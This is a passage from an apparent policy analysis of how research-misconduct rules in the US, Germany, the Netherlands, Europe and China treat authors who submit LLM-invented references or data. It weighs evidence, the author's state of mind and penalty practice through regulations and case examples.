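LLMs also introduce errors into references to papers that authors have read. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search. They gave the models the titles and author names of 931 real papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a format many researchers use to store references. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. The models got 92.7% of the details right for older, highly cited papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

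Of the 1,372 entries with errors, 65.2% had only one or two minor ones, such as a wrong or missing page range or DOI. In only 1.0%, the model had replaced at least three details with those of another paper. When the models revised their entries against a publisher's record, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

An author who asks an LLM only to format a reference can easily end up with an entry like these. The LLM produced the error and the author did not check the entry, but the cited paper exists and may fully support the claim. A rule against "unchecked LLM output" that ignored whether the cited paper exists would treat a wrong page number as seriously as an invented study.

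### Which evidence is strongest

Chatbot remarks left in the text are the best evidence of unchecked LLM output, because they point directly to an LLM and any reader would have noticed them. They require no database search, and the one obvious innocent explanation, that the paper is about chatbots and quotes one, is easy to check. Such a remark does not prove that any reference is false or that the authors neglected the rest of the paper.

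Several wholly invented references are nearly as strong, once someone has searched for each one. An author might copy one from a database, but is much less likely to copy five from different places. The references may also resemble one another. Eleven of İlter's 13 came from two papers. In one, the same two invented co-authors appeared on separate references, and the other credited real systems to generic pairs of names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa". İlter thinks independent human slips are a less plausible explanation for these clusters, but does not consider the cause proved. The authors could have copied a whole block from one earlier paper, so an investigator should check for such a paper. Even if they did, they cannot have opened any of the works.

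Most cases are less clear, because nearly nine in ten of the affected papers that Xu and colleagues found had only one invalid reference. If the cited work does not exist, one such reference shows that the authors broke a rule requiring them to verify what they cite, but by itself it rarely proves that an LLM was responsible.

One reference with the wrong authors is even weaker evidence, because the work exists and there are many innocent ways to get a name wrong. İlter found a Nature article by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden cited under the name "Jo, A.", probably because a database had picked up the credit for the illustrator, Paweł Jońca. The evidence is stronger when every author is wrong and other details are impossible. Denny and colleagues found a reference with a real title, four wrong authors and a starting page on which no paper in those proceedings begins.

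An AI-text detector's result is the weakest evidence of all. Detectors such as Pangram assess only whether an LLM wrote the prose. Badalova and Mayr point out that these tools do not test whether references exist or whether their details are correct. Many careful authors now use LLMs for their prose. Of the researchers who answered Xu and colleagues' question on the subject, 87% used AI tools in their research, mostly to polish text. Even a correct result is therefore no evidence that the authors failed to check what they submitted.

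## Grading the fault: honest error, negligence, recklessness and intent

Proof that an author submitted an invented reference unchecked doesn't settle how blameworthy the author was. One author may not have realised that LLMs invent references, while another knew and didn't check. US research misconduct rules treat the two very differently and also influence how other countries handle misconduct, as Resnik and Hosseini (2026) point out in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*.

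The main US rule for biomedical research is Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (42 CFR Part 93). It covers research supported by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and grant applications, whether or not they succeed. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised the rule in September 2024. The revised rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2025, but institutions did not have to apply it until 1 January 2026. A comparison by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2024) shows that which version applies depends on when the institution received the allegation. The revised rule applies to a complaint received in 2026 about a 2025 paper. The 2005 version still applies to complaints received before 2026, unless the institution and the accused researcher both choose the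 new one in writing.

### The federal definitions

Research misconduct is limited to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Fabrication is inventing data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without proper credit.

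The institution must also show that the researcher more likely than not departed significantly from accepted practice, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The 2005 rule did not define those three terms. Under the revised rule, people act intentionally when they act "with the aim of carrying out the act" and knowingly when they act "with awareness of the act". They act recklessly when they do or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

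Negligence falls below this threshold, so an author who took too little care but did not know of the risk has not committed misconduct in the federal sense. The Office of Research Integrity's guidance *State of Mind* (May 2026) states explicitly that showing a researcher should have taken more care is not enough unless the researcher knew of the risk "under the particular circumstances". The guidance is not binding, but universities have good reason to follow it because the office reviews their findings.

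Suppose an LLM prepares a table of experimental results and invents some of the figures. The author's fault could be honest error, negligence, recklessness or intent.

| State of mind | What the author did | Can it be federal misconduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Compared the table with the raw data but overlooked an invented figure | No |
| Negligence | Submitted the table unchecked, unaware that an LLM might invent figures | No |
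| Recklessness | Knew that LLMs can invent figures, did not care, and submitted the table unchecked | Yes |
| Knowledge | Noticed that some figures were invented and submitted the table anyway | Yes |
| Intent | Asked the LLM to invent figures and reported them as real | Yes |

Honest error and negligence overlap, because people can make careless mistakes in good faith. The difference hardly matters under the federal rule, which counts neither as misconduct. It matters much more to a journal or preprint server that penalises carelessness under its own rules, since an author who checked and missed something deserves more leniency than one who didn't check.

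### Who has to prove honest error

The institution has to prove misconduct, including the researcher's state of mind. The researcher has to prove any "affirmative defense", a legal term for a reason why apparent wrongdoing should not count as wrongdoing. *More Than a Box to Check*, by the lawyers Thaler and Simon, describes honest error as such a defence. But the committee must give "due consideration" to credible evidence of honest error when it decides whether the institution has proved its case.

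The institution's burden of proving recklessness can be reconciled with the author's burden of proving honest error. If the evidence is evenly balanced on whether the author knew of the risk, the institution has not proved recklessness, so the author should be cleared even without proving honest error.

Authors still have a strong incentive to explain themselves. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025), institutions need not disprove honest error when nobody has raised it and no evidence points to it. They must consider any such evidence, whoever provides it.

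HHS proposed to define honest error, then dropped the definition after several commenters objected that it did not make the rule clearer. It also dropped a proposal to bar institutions from finding honest error before opening a full investigation, so they can close such a case at the inquiry, a preliminary stage that should normally take no more than 90 days. A finding of misconduct always requires a full investigation. Closing a case at the inquiry helps someone with one bad reference and a credible explanation, because a long investigation can do a lot of damage even if it clears them.

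### How institutions have struggled with recklessness

Before the 2024 revision, university committees had to work out for themselves what recklessness meant. Caron, Dohan and colleagues (2023), in *Defining "recklessness" in research misconduct proceedings*, report that recklessness was hard to distinguish from negligence, especially when the accused was a senior scientist who had supervised the work but not done it. In July 2023 the Office of Research Integrity's website listed 33 cases with penalties still in force. Only two of the case summaries gave recklessness as the sole basis for the finding. For most of the others, Caron and colleagues could not tell which state of mind the office had found.

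Thaler and Simon criticize committees for treating intent as a formality. When a committee finds that someone acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", the researcher cannot tell which accusation to answer. The 2026 guidance should reduce this problem. It lets an institution find that a researcher acted both intentionally and knowingly, but does not let it combine a finding of recklessness with either of the others.

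Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against the office's findings, had meanwhile begun to fill the gap. In 2011 a judge described a researcher's failure to review all his lab notes before reporting results as "certainly reckless", although the decision rested on knowing and intentional misconduct. In 2017 Frank Sauer argued that saboteurs had manipulated the images in his papers and grant applications. The judge held that sabotage, even if it had occurred, would not excuse Sauer, because he had repeatedly reported the images as his own without a review that should have exposed their flaws. "The LLM made it up" is a very similar defence and would presumably fail for the same reason, at least where the false material was repeated and obvious.

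The most influential decision, in 2018, concerned Christian Kreipke, whose grant applications, articles and posters contained 23 instances of false material. The judge called this reckless on two separate grounds. The first was objective, that including data without validating them shows a lack of proper care and indifference to the risk that they are false. The second was subjective, that Kreipke assumed the material was reliable even though he knew that the laboratory was disorganised and that almost everyone there had access to the computers and notebooks.

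These two grounds can lead to opposite results for an author who relied on an LLM. Failing to check the output is reckless in itself on the objective ground, but on the subjective ground the author must also have had some reason to distrust it. The 2024 definition is subjective because it refers to a "known risk", and the 2026 guidance confirms that a departure from accepted practice does not establish recklessness by itself.

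Other funders may separate negligence from recklessness differently. The National Science Foundation (NSF, 2021) describes recklessness, knowledge and intent as a continuum in its guidance for investigation committees. Its inspector general's definition of recklessness, quoted by Caron and colleagues, includes taking a risk without thinking about the consequences, "even if the subject did not fully realize the risk". Read literally, that could cover an author who never considered whether an LLM's output was true. The same author would probably be only negligent under the HHS definition.

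Caron and colleagues proposed testing whether the researcher included false material without verifying it, and whether the researcher took sufficient steps to reduce the risk. This test is easier for a committee to apply than the term "recklessness" alone, but it predates the HHS definition and does not directly address what the researcher knew, so a committee using it today would have to add that question.

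Caron and colleagues also suggested a "more radical" idea, a lesser charge of gross negligence for failing to supervise or verify research. Committees are reluctant to put a careless supervisor in the same category as somebody who invents data, and sometimes make no finding at all. The lesser charge would suit unchecked LLM output because a committee could condemn serious carelessness without calling it fraud. But it would require a change in the regulations, and Caron and colleagues fear that a loosely worded version would overwhelm institutions with complaints about poor supervision. A university can do something similar by disciplining staff under its own professional standards, as the University of Oregon's category of "unacceptable research practices" allows.

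### Whether an invented reference is fabrication

State of mind matters only if there was fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Placeholder numbers from an LLM that are reported as results are plainly made-up data. An invented reference is harder to classify, because fabrication concerns "data or results" and a reference is usually neither.

Federal statements on fabricated citations have become narrower. In July 2025, NIH warned that AI use could lead to "plagiarism, fabricated citations, or other kinds of research misconduct". This wording, quoted in the University of Maine's *NIH Notice*, implies that a fabricated citation is itself misconduct. In May 2026, NIH and Office of Research Integrity staff said in joint reminders that presenting nonexistent, AI-generated references "overtly as real" could constitute data fabrication (NIH, 2026).

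The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) issued its guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. The guidance left the legal standard unchanged, according to *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance* by the consulting firm Ankura. A hallucinated citation may not count as fabrication when references are not data, but it could in a literature review, where references may be data. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* gives researchers the same reading and warns that invented references may break a funder's or journal's policies in any context.

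Resnik and Hosseini had made much the same distinction in March 2026, having previously believed that hallucinated citations were never misconduct. They use the US Office of Management and Budget's definition of research data as recorded factual material that scientists commonly accept as "necessary to validate research findings". Most citations do not meet this definition because they credit earlier work, give background or justify a method, and the findings would stand without them. But in review articles and in bibliometric research, which studies patterns in the published literature, the cited works can be the evidence.

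One of their hypothetical examples is a systematic review of a drug's side effects. It reports that five of 100 articles mention a particular reaction, but an LLM invented those five articles. The author has made up the evidence for a finding, just as a laboratory scientist would by inventing five patients. In another, nonexistent papers distort a study of how the average number of authors per article has grown.

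The examples are convincing but unusually clear. Many reviews discuss the literature without counting anything, and even a systematic review cites some works only for background. If the test is whether a finding depends on the reference, a committee has to check what each invented reference supports, because the type of article is not enough to show this.

Resnik and Hosseini concede that treating citations as data is "novel (and perhaps even radical)" and that the officials who wrote the federal definition probably weren't thinking of hallucinated citations, but they reply that they are applying the definition's existing rationale to a new technology. They also answer the worry that universities will be overwhelmed by allegations, saying that most hallucinated citations do not function as data and that they are not asking universities to search old papers for offenders. Both replies are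 reasonable, but they work only because the claim is so limited. Anyone arguing that every invented reference is fabrication would have to drop the requirement that fabrication involve data or results.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* goes further and equates invented references with falsification. It argues that scientific claims need evidence, and that citations let readers trace that evidence back to earlier work, which they can't do when a source is invented. The comparison relies on the rules of IEEE and ACM, which are free to define falsification more broadly for their own members and publications than the federal government does.

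The argument that an invented reference counts as falsification is weak under the federal definition, which requires someone to manipulate the research process, or to change or omit data or results. An invented reference in an introduction misrepresents what other people have published, but it doesn't change the account of the author's own research. The rule also defines the "research record" as a record of data or results, and lists journal articles only as one of the places where these may appear. This weakens the claim that a false reference in an article makes the record inaccurate.

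Resnik and Hosseini reject the falsification label for a different reason. They argue that an LLM that hallucinates a citation makes something up rather than changing something that existed. This reasoning overlooks errors in references to real papers. If an LLM gave real papers the wrong number of authors in their bibliometric example, the average would be just as wrong as if it had invented the papers. They class references with small bibliographic errors as poor scholarship, which is sensible almost everywhere else, but in that study the errors would change the data and could amount to falsification.

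Under the narrow federal reading, a researcher who invents a reference to decorate an introduction may escape a federal finding even though the lie was intentional, while one who recklessly lets an LLM invent the studies in a systematic review may face one. The federal rule covers data and results, and leaves most other dishonesty to universities, journals and funders acting under their own policies.

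### Whether failing to check is reckless

The federal definition of recklessness requires indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. If an invented background reference does not count as fabrication, ignoring the risk of one is not reckless under this definition, however careless it is. The dispute therefore matters mainly for unchecked tables and images, reviews whose references serve as data, and text that an LLM may have copied from someone else.

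Resnik and Hosseini argue that failing to check is reckless in those cases. LLMs are well known for inventing facts and citations and for reproducing other people's text, so a researcher who doesn't check the output shows indifference to the risk. They compare such a researcher to a reckless driver, who "does not care about the dangers they pose to others".

This argument assumes that because a risk is well known, the particular author knew about it. The 2026 guidance, which appeared two months after their paper, requires that the author actually knew. A clinician using a chatbot for the first time may not know that it can produce a convincing reference to a trial that never took place, and that ignorance is a reason to call the clinician negligent.

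A committee needs no confession to find that an author more likely than not knew of the risk. By 2026, that is a fair inference about many researchers, and a machine learning researcher would struggle to claim ignorance. The same omission can therefore be reckless in an expert and negligent in a novice. This distinction is fair, but it makes a uniform penalty harder to defend.

Improvements in LLMs complicate the inference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* reports that repeated attempts to make ChatGPT 5 produce a wholly fabricated citation failed, although its citations consistently contained extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. An author who has checked dozens of such references and found that every work exists may believe that fabrication is no longer a risk. Such an author could be careless without being indifferent. That belief is less plausible when the author asked the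 LLM for data it had no way of obtaining.

Investigators also have to distinguish indifference from forgetfulness. An author who marks a table "check before submission" and then overlooks the note on the night of the deadline knew of the risk and cared about it. Most people would call this negligence. A claim of forgetting is harder to believe when the same thing has happened in three papers.

A reckless author commits misconduct only if they also depart significantly from accepted practice. Many of the researchers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed paste in references unchecked, but a widespread bad habit is a poor defence because the revised rule defines accepted practices by reference to funders' requirements and commonly accepted professional codes or norms. NIH's advice to confirm that references and other information are accurate may help a university show what the norm is.

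### Evidence of what the author knew

The Office of Research Integrity recommends that committees look for evidence of knowledge in emails, successive drafts, file metadata and interviews. When an author has used an LLM, the chat history may be the most revealing record. It could show that the author asked whether the references were real, or read a warning that the figures were only illustrative. It could equally show that the author repeatedly tried to verify the references or figures. The University of Arizona advises researchers to keep all chat logs for this reason.

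General warnings are weaker evidence that a researcher knew the risk. Penn State's *Generative AI in Research* warns that AI may "hallucinate references, data, or results", but a university web page does not prove that a particular researcher read it. A record of attending a training course is better evidence, and an earlier incident is better still, because someone who has already had to correct an invented reference can hardly deny knowing that LLMs produce them.

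A signed declaration that the authors have checked every reference and figure shows that they were told to check. If they did not check, the declaration is also false. It is weaker evidence if it was one of twenty boxes on a submission form, or if one author ticked it for the whole group.

Disclosing AI use can help or hurt an author accused of misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's guidance treats disclosure as possible evidence for the defence, because an author who openly describes using an LLM is probably not trying to deceive anyone. Disclosure does not excuse a use that departs from accepted practice, and an inaccurate disclosure looks worse for the author. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* describes a paper whose authors acknowledged using AI only for grammar, although the link in one reference, to a real work, contained a tag that ChatGPT adds. The tag is good evidence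 that the disclosure was incomplete, but not that anyone knew of a false reference.

Recklessness is harder to establish if the author opened most of the cited works but missed one, or used a search tool that appeared to retrieve real papers. The guidance on honest error directs institutions to consider whether other researchers could easily have made the same mistake, whether it was isolated, and whether the author took reasonable steps to correct it. It also mentions the researcher who readily admits a mistake but does not try to explain how it happened, which is presumably a reason for doubt. In cases with many errors, a committee can ask whether most of them favour the author's hypothesis, since random mistakes should not all point the same way.

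Under the revised rule, it is evidence of misconduct if a researcher intentionally or knowingly destroys research records after learning of an allegation, or claims to have records but refuses to hand them over. The 2005 rule could also count a failure to keep adequate records against the researcher. HHS has not ruled out unfavourable inferences in other circumstances, but an author who routinely deleted old chats before anyone complained is in a much better position than one who deleted them afterwards.

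An AI detector's score cannot fill such gaps. Ankura calls a positive result "a lead, not a verdict", and the Office of Research Integrity tells institutions to look beyond detectors when deciding whether the evidence proves misconduct.

Some institutions have changed their definitions of misconduct to address AI directly. NSF's current policy, as quoted by NIH, covers misconduct committed through "tools, including [AI]-based tools", and the University of Oregon's *Allegations of Research Misconduct/Research Integrity* contains very similar language. This makes it harder for authors to blame the software but does not make them liable for everything it does, since Oregon still requires intent, knowledge or recklessness.

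In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, Spector-Bagdady calls for standards set in advance because LLMs may increase unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. For references, such a standard could require authors to open every work they cite. An editor could enforce it without deciding what the author knew about LLMs, and a university investigating a later case would have much clearer evidence that the author had been warned.

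## How regulators and funders match the penalty to the fault

After a finding of misconduct, the US health department (HHS) weighs the factors in section 93.408 of the federal rule and then chooses from a long list of measures. The factors only distinguish degrees of misconduct, because carelessness alone is not misconduct under the rule. They are still useful to a journal or preprint server, since they cover many things that a flat penalty leaves out.

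### The factors in the federal rule

Under the rule, a penalty should fit the seriousness of the misconduct and the need to protect public health, the research process and public money. These aims can conflict. Someone who invented a dataset, confessed and left research permanently has committed serious misconduct but poses little further risk. HHS does not say how to balance the two aims, and it gives the factors no fixed weights.

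The first factor on the list is whether the researcher acted knowingly or intentionally, or only recklessly. An author who asked an LLM to invent a table of results should therefore get a heavier penalty than one who submitted an LLM's table unchecked, knowing it might be false and not caring, though the rule does not specify how much heavier.

The next factor is whether the misconduct was isolated or part of a "continuing or prior pattern of dishonest conduct". An author with unchecked LLM output in three papers has a pattern of carelessness, but this probably doesn't count as dishonesty unless somebody had pointed out the problem after the first paper.

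Officials then consider whether the misconduct had a significant impact on the research record, research subjects, other researchers, institutions or public health. They consider proposed research as well as published research, so false data in a grant application can increase the penalty. Impact depends partly on luck, for example on whether a referee catches an invented table.

Accepting responsibility lowers the penalty. Those applying the rule consider whether the researcher admitted the conduct, cooperated, showed remorse and an understanding of its seriousness, and took steps to correct it or prevent a repeat. An author who relied on an LLM can do much to meet the last of these by correcting the paper and checking earlier ones for the same fault.

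Blaming others counts against a researcher, which creates a difficulty for anyone who explains that an LLM invented the figures. That explanation shifts the blame unless the researcher also accepts that they should have checked the figures. Officials need to apply this factor carefully, because a researcher who truthfully reports that a student prepared the table is giving evidence rather than shifting blame.

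Retaliation against complainants, witnesses or committee members also makes the penalty heavier, even though it is separate from the original fault, because people will not report misconduct if they expect to suffer for it. Officials also ask whether the researcher is a responsible steward of research resources, mainly to judge future risk. Finally, they can consider anything else relevant to the case.

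Some mitigating arguments achieve little, as a 1993 appeal shows. Paul Langlois, a research fellow at NIH, had fabricated data on how a blood protein binds to guinea pig cells. When colleagues tried to repeat the work, he doctored their materials so they would get the same result. He accepted the misconduct findings but wanted his three-year debarment to start from 1990, when he left NIH. He argued that he had received no federal research funds since then, had learned his lesson and was early in his career.

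In *Dr. Paul F. Langlois, DAB No. 1409* (1993), a Departmental Appeals Board panel recommended the full three years from the date of the final decision. It saw no remorse in his leaving NIH just as an investigation began, especially since he then refused to cooperate. His assurance that he had learned his lesson was not enough without evidence of steps to repair the harm or prevent a repeat. His inexperience did not help him because he had not shown that it left him unaware of how serious his conduct was. That reasoning leaves some room for leniency toward a novice who did not know that an LLM could invent data, though such a person should not be found reckless in the first place.

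None of the factors mentions AI, although the Office of Research Integrity is funding research on AI-generated fake citations, according to its news page *ORI Offers Opportunities to Co-Sponsor Events*.

### From a correction to debarment

The mildest measures are a letter of reprimand and a request to correct or retract a paper. Certification is more demanding, because the researcher or the institution must vouch that the data in an application or report are genuine. Supervision means that another researcher at the institution oversees the work. Both certification and supervision let the researcher keep working with federal money.

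HHS can also exclude researchers from advisory roles, such as reviewing grant applications or sitting on committees. A senior professor would lose some influence, but the exclusion may not affect a postdoctoral researcher who would not have been invited anyway. If the problem concerns a particular grant, HHS can restrict, suspend or end it, and seek to recover money already spent.

Debarment is the harshest measure and applies across the federal government. According to an analysis by Parrish Law Offices in Science Editor, it also blocks student loans, federally backed mortgages and payment for treating patients covered by government health programmes. For a clinician, losing those payments could matter much more than losing a research grant.

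Certification seems the best match for unchecked LLM output. It makes the author do the checking they skipped and doesn't stop them from working. Debarment makes more sense for someone whose assurances nobody can rely on.

The 2005 version of the rule, reproduced on the legal website Chan Robles, listed debarment among HHS's ordinary measures. The 2024 revision removed debarment from the list, so the 93.408 factors no longer formally govern it. The Office of Research Integrity can refer a case to a debarring official, who follows government-wide regulations.

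Those regulations list their own factors, under the eCFR heading *What factors may influence the debarring official's decision?* Many are the same, including a pattern of wrongdoing, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility. But the official may also consider potential harm, so the outcome depends less on luck. Other factors are whether the person planned or initiated the wrongdoing and whether they reported it to the agency promptly, which gives an author who finds invented data in their own paper a reason to come forward.

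The length of a debarment depends on how serious its cause was. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *How long may my debarment last?*, it should generally not exceed three years, but officials may impose a longer term if circumstances warrant it. The Department of Commerce's *Suspension and Debarment Guidance Recommendations* (2024) advise officials to clearly record their basis for the period, particularly if it is not three years. This could make three years the standard term rather than the usual maximum, because officials would have to explain a shorter term as much as a longer one.

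### How often HHS imposes penalties, and for how long

Federal findings are rare. In *Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams* (2019), Hussinger and Pellens counted 232 cases that the Office of Research Integrity published between 1993 and 2014, or between ten and eleven a year. The office made six findings in 2024 and two in 2025, but the drop is not evidence that researchers are behaving better. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) reported that the 2025 total was the lowest since at least 2006 and linked the drop to scrutiny of staff cuts and leadership changes at the office.

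Most university findings of misconduct lead to no federal penalty. Mondaq's *Office of Research Integrity Releases 2024 Annual Report* shows that the office declined to pursue 43 cases after an investigation in 2024. The Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that in such cases the institution has found misconduct, but the office considers a separate finding unwarranted, the institution's own measures sufficient, or both. On those figures, about seven in eight cases in which an institution had found misconduct ended without a federal finding, so federal penalties are a poor guide to what usually happens to someone whom a university finds guilty.

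The six findings in 2024 led to six exclusions from advisory roles, five supervision plans, five certification requirements and two debarments. At least one person must have received both debarment and supervision. Supervision can follow debarment, so that a researcher who regains access to federal money works under supervision at first.

Three years has long been the usual term. The Office of Research Integrity's 2003 page *Administrative Actions* gave a range of one to ten years, with three as the norm. The Science Editor analysis, whose figures end in 2015, found that 84 of 106 voluntary exclusions lasted three years. In a voluntary exclusion, the researcher agrees not to seek federal funding for a set time, usually to avoid debarment.

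Several recent sanctions run for three years. In February 2026 the U.S. Office of Research Integrity (ORI) required three years' supervision for Daniel Andrade, a former cancer researcher who had falsified data in two grant applications (Retraction Watch, *U.S. ORI's first finding of 2026*, 2026). A court ruling left another researcher's three-year debarment in place (Retraction Watch, *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction*).

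However, the upper limit of ten years is out of date. In March 2026, HHS debarred Ariel Fernandez, a former Rice University professor, for fifteen years for fabricating or falsifying data in NIH-funded research, according to PolicyRisk's *NIH Bans Rice University Prof for 15 Years Over Research Fraud*. The office found that Fernandez acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly". That wording covers three states of mind, so the finding does not show how much Fernandez's state of mind affected the length of the debarment.

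The Office of Research Integrity's *PHS Administrative Action Report* (2026) listed 31 people with penalties in force on 8 February 2026. Nineteen were debarred, four of them permanently, and the other twelve were under supervision without debarment. Twenty-nine of the 31 were excluded from advisory roles.

This list makes debarment look more common than it is, because a lifetime ban stays on the list for decades, while a three-year supervision plan comes off after three years. Of the 62 new penalties that the Science Editor analysis counted from 2010 to 2015, 41 were certification or supervision, 13 were voluntary exclusions and eight were debarments. In the previous five years, certification and supervision had made up 18 of 58 penalties. Federal penalties had therefore become milder well before LLMs became an issue.

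A misconduct finding also harms a researcher beyond the formal penalty. *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* compared researchers' NIH funding in the five years before and the five years after the office published a finding against them, for findings from 1997 to 2007. Their combined funding fell 70.5%, from $23.2 million to $6.8 million. Funding bans caused some of this drop, and the decline began before the findings were published. Still, anyone setting a penalty should allow for the damage that the investigation and the finding do on their own.

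### Whether similar cases get similar penalties

The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences' *ORI Finds Two Committed Research Misconduct* (2016) describes two settlements from that year which suggest that worse misconduct brings heavier penalties. John Pastorino, an associate professor at Rowan University, falsified or fabricated 58 panels of laboratory images across eight publications, an unpublished paper and a grant application, and accepted a five-year exclusion from federal funding. Kenneth Walker, a former postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pittsburgh, falsified or fabricated data in two published papers, an unpublished paper and two grant applications, and accepted three years of supervision.

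Other comparisons are less reassuring. Andrade received the same three years' supervision as Walker, although the finding against Andrade concerned only grant applications and Walker's false data had reached journals. Langlois was debarred for three years, even though his supervisor had become suspicious and never submitted any of his data for publication. His sabotage and refusal to cooperate may explain the difference, as may the general move towards milder penalties since 1993. A few short case summaries cannot establish the reason, but they suggest that a standard three-year term makes cases look more alike than they are.

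Whether a researcher cooperates with the investigation may predict debarment better than the offence does. According to the Science Editor analysis, all eight debarments between 2010 and 2015 followed a researcher's failure to take part, most often because the researcher had left the country.

But the link is partly a matter of definition, because a researcher who cooperates can settle, and a settlement that bars them from funding is called a voluntary exclusion rather than a debarment. The analysis found that these exclusions last about as long as debarments, so refusing to cooperate may change the penalty's name more than how long the researcher goes without federal money. A debarment does, however, also remove access to the other federal benefits.

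The offence matters too. HHS imposed one of the lifetime debarments on Paul Kornak because of his criminal conviction and his disregard for the safety of people in medical research, and cooperation had little to do with it. The analysis does not compare cooperative and uncooperative researchers who did the same thing, so it cannot show how much each factor matters relative to the other.

Contesting a finding may also lead to a longer exclusion. The law firm reports that researchers who settle quickly generally accept two or three years' exclusion, while those who contest the finding first usually get longer. Evan Dreyer contested the findings against him and later accepted ten years. The firm infers that settling late is the cause, but also says that the slowest cases probably involve more serious proposed penalties, which would produce the same pattern.

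If contesting a case does lengthen the penalty, that is a problem for LLM cases, which often depend on whether the author knew of a risk. This is much easier to dispute in good faith than whether somebody altered an image. An author with a reasonable claim of honest error should not have to risk a penalty several years longer to make it. A fair scheme would give credit for cooperation, such as handing over chat logs, without treating a defence as a refusal to accept responsibility.

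### Germany, the Netherlands and the European code

Germany's main research funder, the German Research Foundation (DFG), sets a lower threshold of fault than HHS. Its rules cover false statements made intentionally or through gross negligence, which roughly means failing to take precautions that should have been obvious to anyone in the same position. A German committee can ask whether ignoring a risk was inexcusable, while an American one must show that the author knew of it. "I didn't know that chatbots invent data" is therefore a weaker defence in Germany, and it gets weaker as the problem becomes better known.

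The DFG's lightest penalty is a written reprimand. It can also withdraw funding, bar the researcher from reviewing, and exclude them from applying for its grants for one to eight years. That range allows a short exclusion for gross negligence and a long one for deliberate fraud. In a 2023 statement on generative AI, the DFG asked authors to disclose which models they used, for what purpose and to what extent, but it did not create a separate scale of penalties.

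The 2018 Dutch code of conduct sorts breaches into research misconduct, questionable research practices and minor shortcomings. The investigating committee considers whether the researcher acted intentionally, with gross negligence, carelessly or out of ignorance, along with the consequences, the researcher's experience and any earlier breaches. It can also consider whether the institution failed in its duties, such as training staff. The institution then decides on any penalty.

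This suits unchecked LLM output well. A committee could call one invented background reference a minor shortcoming and a list of them a questionable practice, and keep "misconduct" for the worst cases. But two committees may well classify the same paper differently, because the code gives the criteria no fixed weights.

The European code from ALLEA is looser still, because it leaves institutions to set the terms of any sanction. It lists concealing the use of AI in drafting a publication as an unacceptable practice. But that provision does not cover the most common kind of case, in which an author discloses using an LLM but never checks its references.

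### China's long bans

China punishes deliberate fraud much more heavily than the United States usually does. Its rules on investigating research misconduct date from 2022, and its National Health Commission has been publishing batches of cases in which hospital staff used paper mills. The news site ScienceNet reproduced the sixth batch, of twelve cases, in *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果* (2026).

In one case from that batch, a doctor at a Tianjin hospital had a paper mill submit a paper with fabricated or falsified data on aspirin and heart damage in rats. The doctor, who was both first and corresponding author, lost access to government research funding for ten years and eligibility for prizes and promotion for five. The doctor also received a formal warning, lost seats on academic committees, and was entered in a national database of serious research misconduct.

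A doctor in Shanxi who had bought experimental data for an unpublished paper was barred from funding for five years, a shorter ban than buyers whose papers were published received. The fault was very similar, so the difference presumably reflects the smaller harm.

Co-authors generally received far lighter penalties. On the aspirin paper, two received a warning, and a third co-author received a warning and lost eligibility for that year's staff awards. In the fifth batch, which the news site Guangming Online published in *第五批涉“论文工厂”学术造假行为调查处理结果公布* (2026), some co-authors had committed no breach and received only cautionary education.

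The funding bans in these cases are fairly consistent in length. Lead authors whose papers were published were banned for ten years, whether they had bought data, bought the entire paper or paid a mill to submit it. The additional penalties vary more, perhaps because each author's employer imposes them. One first author who bought data was ineligible for promotion for a year, while the doctor with the aspirin paper was ineligible for five. The same first author could not recruit graduate students for three years, and a lead author in Dalian who had bought a paper could not do so for six. The doctor faced no such restriction.

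The government tightened enforcement further in 2026. In September a deputy science minister, Qiu Yong, described a campaign against papers retracted for misconduct and a plan for ministries to check retracted papers routinely. The journalist Zhou Yifei reported in *科技部：牵头开展学术不端撤稿论文专项整治工作* (2026) that officials consult the database of serious offenders when they award grants and prizes and elect members of the national academies. They also punish the businesses and online shops that sell papers, which is a far better way to stop a paper mill than punishing its customers one at a time. In November, Shaanxi province replaced its 2021 interim rules with new ones from 13 departments, according to People's Daily Online's *陕西13部门联手为科研诚信立新规* (2026).

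These cases all involve paper mills, so they do not show how China would punish an honest author who trusted a chatbot. In guidance issued in December 2023, the science ministry told researchers not to use AI-generated references without verifying them. A ten-year ban for breaking that instruction would be hard to defend because it would punish a careless author as severely as someone who had bought a paper.

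### The systems compared

The table shows how each system would probably treat the same false data under three degrees of fault. The American entries for reckless and deliberate conduct are approximate because published findings often do not separate the two.

| System | Careless | Reckless or grossly negligent | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (HHS) | No federal penalty; the university or journal may act | If reckless, often supervision and certification for about three years; gross negligence alone is not enough | Supervision or exclusion from funding, often for three years; up to fifteen years or life in the worst cases |
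| Germany (DFG) | Ordinary negligence is not misconduct | Reprimand, or exclusion from grants for one year or more | Same measures, with exclusion for up to eight years |
| Netherlands | Usually a minor shortcoming or questionable practice | Questionable practice or misconduct, depending on the other criteria; the institution sets the penalty | Usually misconduct; the institution sets the penalty |
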